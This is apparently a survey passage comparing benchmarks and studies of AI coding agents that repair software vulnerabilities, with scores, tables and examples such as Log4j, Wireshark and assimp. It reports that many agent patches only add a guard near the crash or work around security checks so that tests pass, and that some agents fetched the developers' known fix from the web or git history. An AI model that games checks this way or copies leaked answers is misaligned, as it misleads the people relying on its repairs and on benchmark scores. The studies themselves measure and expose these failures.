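Every AutoPatchBench case starts with a crash that a fuzzer has already found. Shi and colleagues measured how much this head start helps agents, which are language models that can open files, edit them and run commands by themselves. Their benchmark, CyberGym-E2E, has 920 vulnerabilities from projects that OSS-Fuzz covers, and each task comes in two versions. In the repair-only version, the agent gets the crash input and the crash log. In the full version, it gets only the code and must find a vulnerability, write an input that triggers it and then repair it.

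With a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 87.1% of the repair-only tasks and 65.9% of the full tasks, which give credit for any vulnerability the agent finds and repairs. Only 22.2% of the full tasks ended with a patch that also stopped the crash OSS-Fuzz had recorded. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 82.3% on repair but 19.2% on the full version of the first 615 tasks, partly because more than half of its runs hit the spending limit. Since two models with similar repair scores differed so much on the full tasks, a patching score is a poor guide to how well a model finds flaws. This matters less where a fuzzer finds the flaws, as in OSS-Fuzz.

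AutoPatchBench also covers only C and C++, and only errors that a fuzzer and sanitizers can detect. These tools can miss a flaw that lets one user read another's files, because it may never crash the program.

Finally, the score does not show whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch. They may reject a patch that is correct but slow or needlessly complicated. Many open-source developers have also published rules on AI-written contributions, as Kilian and Ingram note, because reviewing bad ones takes a lot of time.

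### How far patching agents have come

Shen and colleagues designed PatchBench to be hard. They chose vulnerabilities from ARVO that the developers had fixed outside the functions in the stack trace. They moved each one into a newer version of the same project and rewrote the code around it, for example by renaming variables and restructuring loops, so that the old fix no longer fitted. This gave them 213 tasks from 32 projects. Each agent got the source code, the sanitizer report, the crash input and commands for building and running the program. The agents had no web access and, in most cases, a budget of $5 per task.

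To solve a task, a patch had to stop the crash and its variants, match the reference patch's results on harmless inputs without causing sanitizer errors, and pass every unit test that the reference version passed.

The best of the 11 agents, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks and solved 59.2%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped the crash in 97.7% and solved 56.8% with Claude Opus 4.8. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 increased the share Codex solved only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

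Ranking agents by crash-stopping rate can put them in the wrong order. OpenHands, an open-source agent, stopped 96.2% of crashes with GPT-5 and 77.9% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it solved slightly more tasks with Gemini (44.1% versus 42.3%).

Three of the agents came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in which the US defence research agency DARPA tested systems that find and repair vulnerabilities automatically. Even with the newest models in the study, they did worse than the best general-purpose agents. Shen and colleagues blame this partly on restrictions that made sense for weaker models. One component of Atlantis, the best of the three, can change only one function per patch. Meta's 2025 patch generator has the same limit.

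Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of progress because it repeats an older test. The team, which built Atlantis, ran ten combinations of agent and model on 63 vulnerabilities that experts had written for the competition, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Each agent had up to three attempts and received the error messages from any failed attempt. The team then reviewed the patches by hand.

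The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities (71%), and the weakest about 36 (57%). In the 2025 test, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 33 (52%). Each combination ran only once, so small differences could be due to chance, but a gain of about 12 repairs over the 2025 test on the same cases is substantial.

The Java cases include mistakes that AutoPatchBench could not test. One is a variant of a famous flaw in Log4j, a logging library, that could let an attacker make a program load code from a remote server. Many agents restricted the lookup feature that caused the flaw to certain protocols, but the correct fix was to disable it entirely.

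The table sets the designs side by side.

| Test | Cases | What a patch must do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPatchBench-Lite, 2025 | 113 C and C++ crashes, each with its cause in one function | Stop the crash, survive fuzzing and match the reference patch's internal values | 10.6% |
| PatchBench | 213 C and C++ vulnerabilities with fixes outside the stack trace | Stop the crash and its variants, match the reference patch's results and pass unit tests | 59.2% |
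| CyberGym-E2E, repair only | 920 C and C++ vulnerabilities | Stop the crash and pass the developers' tests | 87.1% |
| Team Atlanta's rerun | 63 vulnerabilities written for a competition, in C and Java | Stop the crash, pass existing tests and satisfy human reviewers | about 71% |

None of these results can be compared directly with AutoPatchBench's 5–11%. Meta's 2025 models could see and change only the functions in the stack trace, while the later agents could search the whole program. The bugs also differ, and PatchBench excludes by design the kind that Meta's generator could handle best. Differences in the checks matter just as much. Shi and colleagues count a patch as successful if it passes the tests, even if it only adds a guard at the point of the crash, and they found that a small share of patches did only this. The rise from 10.6% to 87.1% therefore reflects better models, better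 tools, different bugs and a different standard of success.

### Stopping a crash and repairing the flaw

In Meta's 2025 trial, most of the patches that stopped a crash were wrong. The gap between how many patches stop the crash and how many are correct has since narrowed, but every study that looked for it still found one.

When developers fix a bug, they often add a test for what the program should now do. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used such tests to check AI-written patches. Their benchmark, PVBench, has 209 vulnerabilities from 20 projects. They ran three repair tools, each with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, five times on every vulnerability. Of the 6,270 runs, 2,952 produced a patch that stopped the crash and passed the project's existing tests. Of these patches, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests.

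The failures clustered by bug. For 59 of the 209 vulnerabilities, the tools produced patches that passed the first checks, but none of those patches passed the new tests. For another 65, every such patch also passed the new tests. The average therefore depends heavily on which bugs a benchmark includes, so a set as small as Meta's 136 bugs calls for caution.

The developers' tests are not a perfect standard either. Some compare the exact text of an error message, so they would fail a patch that safely rejects a bad file with a different message. Passing patches can also be flawed. Yu and colleagues read the 1,702 patches that passed and judged that 172 (10.1%) only worked around a security or functional check. Another 264 worked but were slower, used more memory or were less clearly correct than the developers' version, so a maintainer might ask for changes.

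PVBench used models from 2025. Le and colleagues applied the same kind of test to three successive Claude models, on 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' new tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

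The newest model was clearly better at both, but about a third of its patches that stopped the crash still failed the developers' tests. Existing tests revealed little of this problem, since all three models passed them in about 95–97% of cases.

In PatchBench, 81 (39%) of the 207 Codex patches that stopped the original crash failed the full validation. About half of these added a check near the crash that other inputs could bypass. Other agents stopped the crash by changing what the program did. For example, in assimp, a library for reading 3D models, a loop skipped a face of the model without advancing its counter, which caused an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the result.

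Team Atlanta found a smaller gap. Of the patches that passed the automatic checks, its reviewers rejected about 20% from the best combinations and about 40% from the worst. The gap may be smaller because people can accept an unusual but valid repair that an automatic comparison would reject, and because the team did not select its bugs for difficulty. Some of the rejected patches were plainly unsafe. In a case based on Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, many agents relied on a length stated in the packet, which an attacker can set to anything.

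The same team also tested an idea close to one of Meta's suggested remedies. They collected patches for the same bug from several agents and had a model choose the one most likely to be correct. This matched or beat the best single agent in almost every trial. Three candidates worked best on average, and adding more did not reliably help.

### Remembered and leaked fixes

AutoPatchBench consists of old bugs with public fixes, so a model may already have seen the fixes in its training data. Shen and colleagues looked for signs of this in the 300 SEC-bench tasks by measuring how closely each AI-written patch resembled the developers' patch, ignoring comments and the wording of messages. On average, 25% of the agents' patches were very similar to the developers' fix, compared with 11% when the same models saw just the faulty code and could not explore the project.

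Similarity to the developers' fix does not prove that a model remembered it. In OpenEXR, an image library, Codex added the same bounds check in the same place as the developers, but a good programmer might have done so too. Shen and colleagues suspect that the extra context helps a model recall the patch, but it may just help the model understand the code.

Shi and colleagues tested for memory in a different way, by comparing vulnerabilities disclosed before and after a model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 19.4% of the earlier cases and 18.8% of the later ones. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. These figures are for the full task, in which finding the flaw is the hardest part, so an effect on patching could easily go unnoticed.

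An agent can also look up the answer. Le and colleagues describe a case from xz, a compression package for Go, in which the agent's first four actions after reading the bug description were web requests, the last of which fetched the developers' fix. In bluemonday, a library that cleans up HTML, the agent searched the project's record of past changes in git and found an earlier commit with the change it needed. This was sensible, since the bug report mentioned an earlier version of the problem, but it made the task a test of searching rather than repair.

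Neither study measured these effects on AutoPatchBench. Meta's own generator could not search the web or the git history, so this kind of leak did not affect the 2025 scores. It may affect the scores of newer agents that can run commands. According to Le and colleagues, ARVO keeps each project's full git history, and an agent could find the fix there unless whoever runs the benchmark removes that history.

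### Effects of the test setup

Two teams can also get different scores from the same model because they set up the test differently. Le and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.0 stopped the crash in 18 of 25 C and C++ cases without build instructions and in 23 with them, a difference of 20 percentage points. The number of patches that passed the developers' new tests rose only from seven to nine, so the instructions mostly helped the agent stop crashes. The sample is small, and the experiment did not use Meta's cases. But C and C++ projects have no standard way to build, so an agent on AutoPatchBench may well have the same problem if it has to work out the build by itself.

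Some faults are harder to notice. In another of the team's setups, every command Claude Code ran took about two minutes longer than it should have, because the agent was trying to consult a second model for a safety check and the test system had no connection to that model. On a large project, such delays can use up the time limit and look like a failure of the model being tested.

### The score as a training reward

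In a comparison of tools, a wrongly accepted patch only makes one score too high. It does more harm as a training reward, because the model learns to write more patches like it. Leaked fixes are also a problem in training, because copying one produces a correct patch, and rewarding that patch teaches the model to look for answers.

A scoring system can also reject a correct repair, as in an example Le and colleagues give from Fiber, a web framework for Go. An agent fixed the bug correctly and also extended an existing test. The scoring system then tried to add the developers' test to the same file, could not merge the two versions, and recorded a failure. Using that result as a reward in training would discourage the model from writing tests. Le and colleagues did not train a model on such results, so the size of these effects is unknown.

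The uses that Meta proposed also conflict with each other. Once a developer has trained a model on the benchmark's 136 cases, the model's score on them no longer fairly measures how well it repairs unfamiliar bugs.

### Automated patches in OSS-Fuzz

In July 2026, Google added automated patching to OSS-Fuzz, which is close to the situation that AutoPatchBench imitates. CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent, receives the crash details and the source code and writes the patches. Kilian and Ingram write that it explores several possible causes in parallel before it chooses a patch.

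Google tests each patch in an isolated environment. The program must compile, the crash must stop, and the tests of its normal functions must still pass. Google engineers then review the patch before the maintainers see it. Google withholds patches from projects whose rules restrict AI-written code, and any project can opt out.

The automatic checks that Google lists are similar to the first stage of PVBench. Of the patches that passed that stage, 42.3% failed the developers' new tests. CodeMender is a different system and may do much better, but the comparison shows why the human review is important. Kilian and Ingram do not report how many patches the engineers have rejected or how many the maintainers have accepted.
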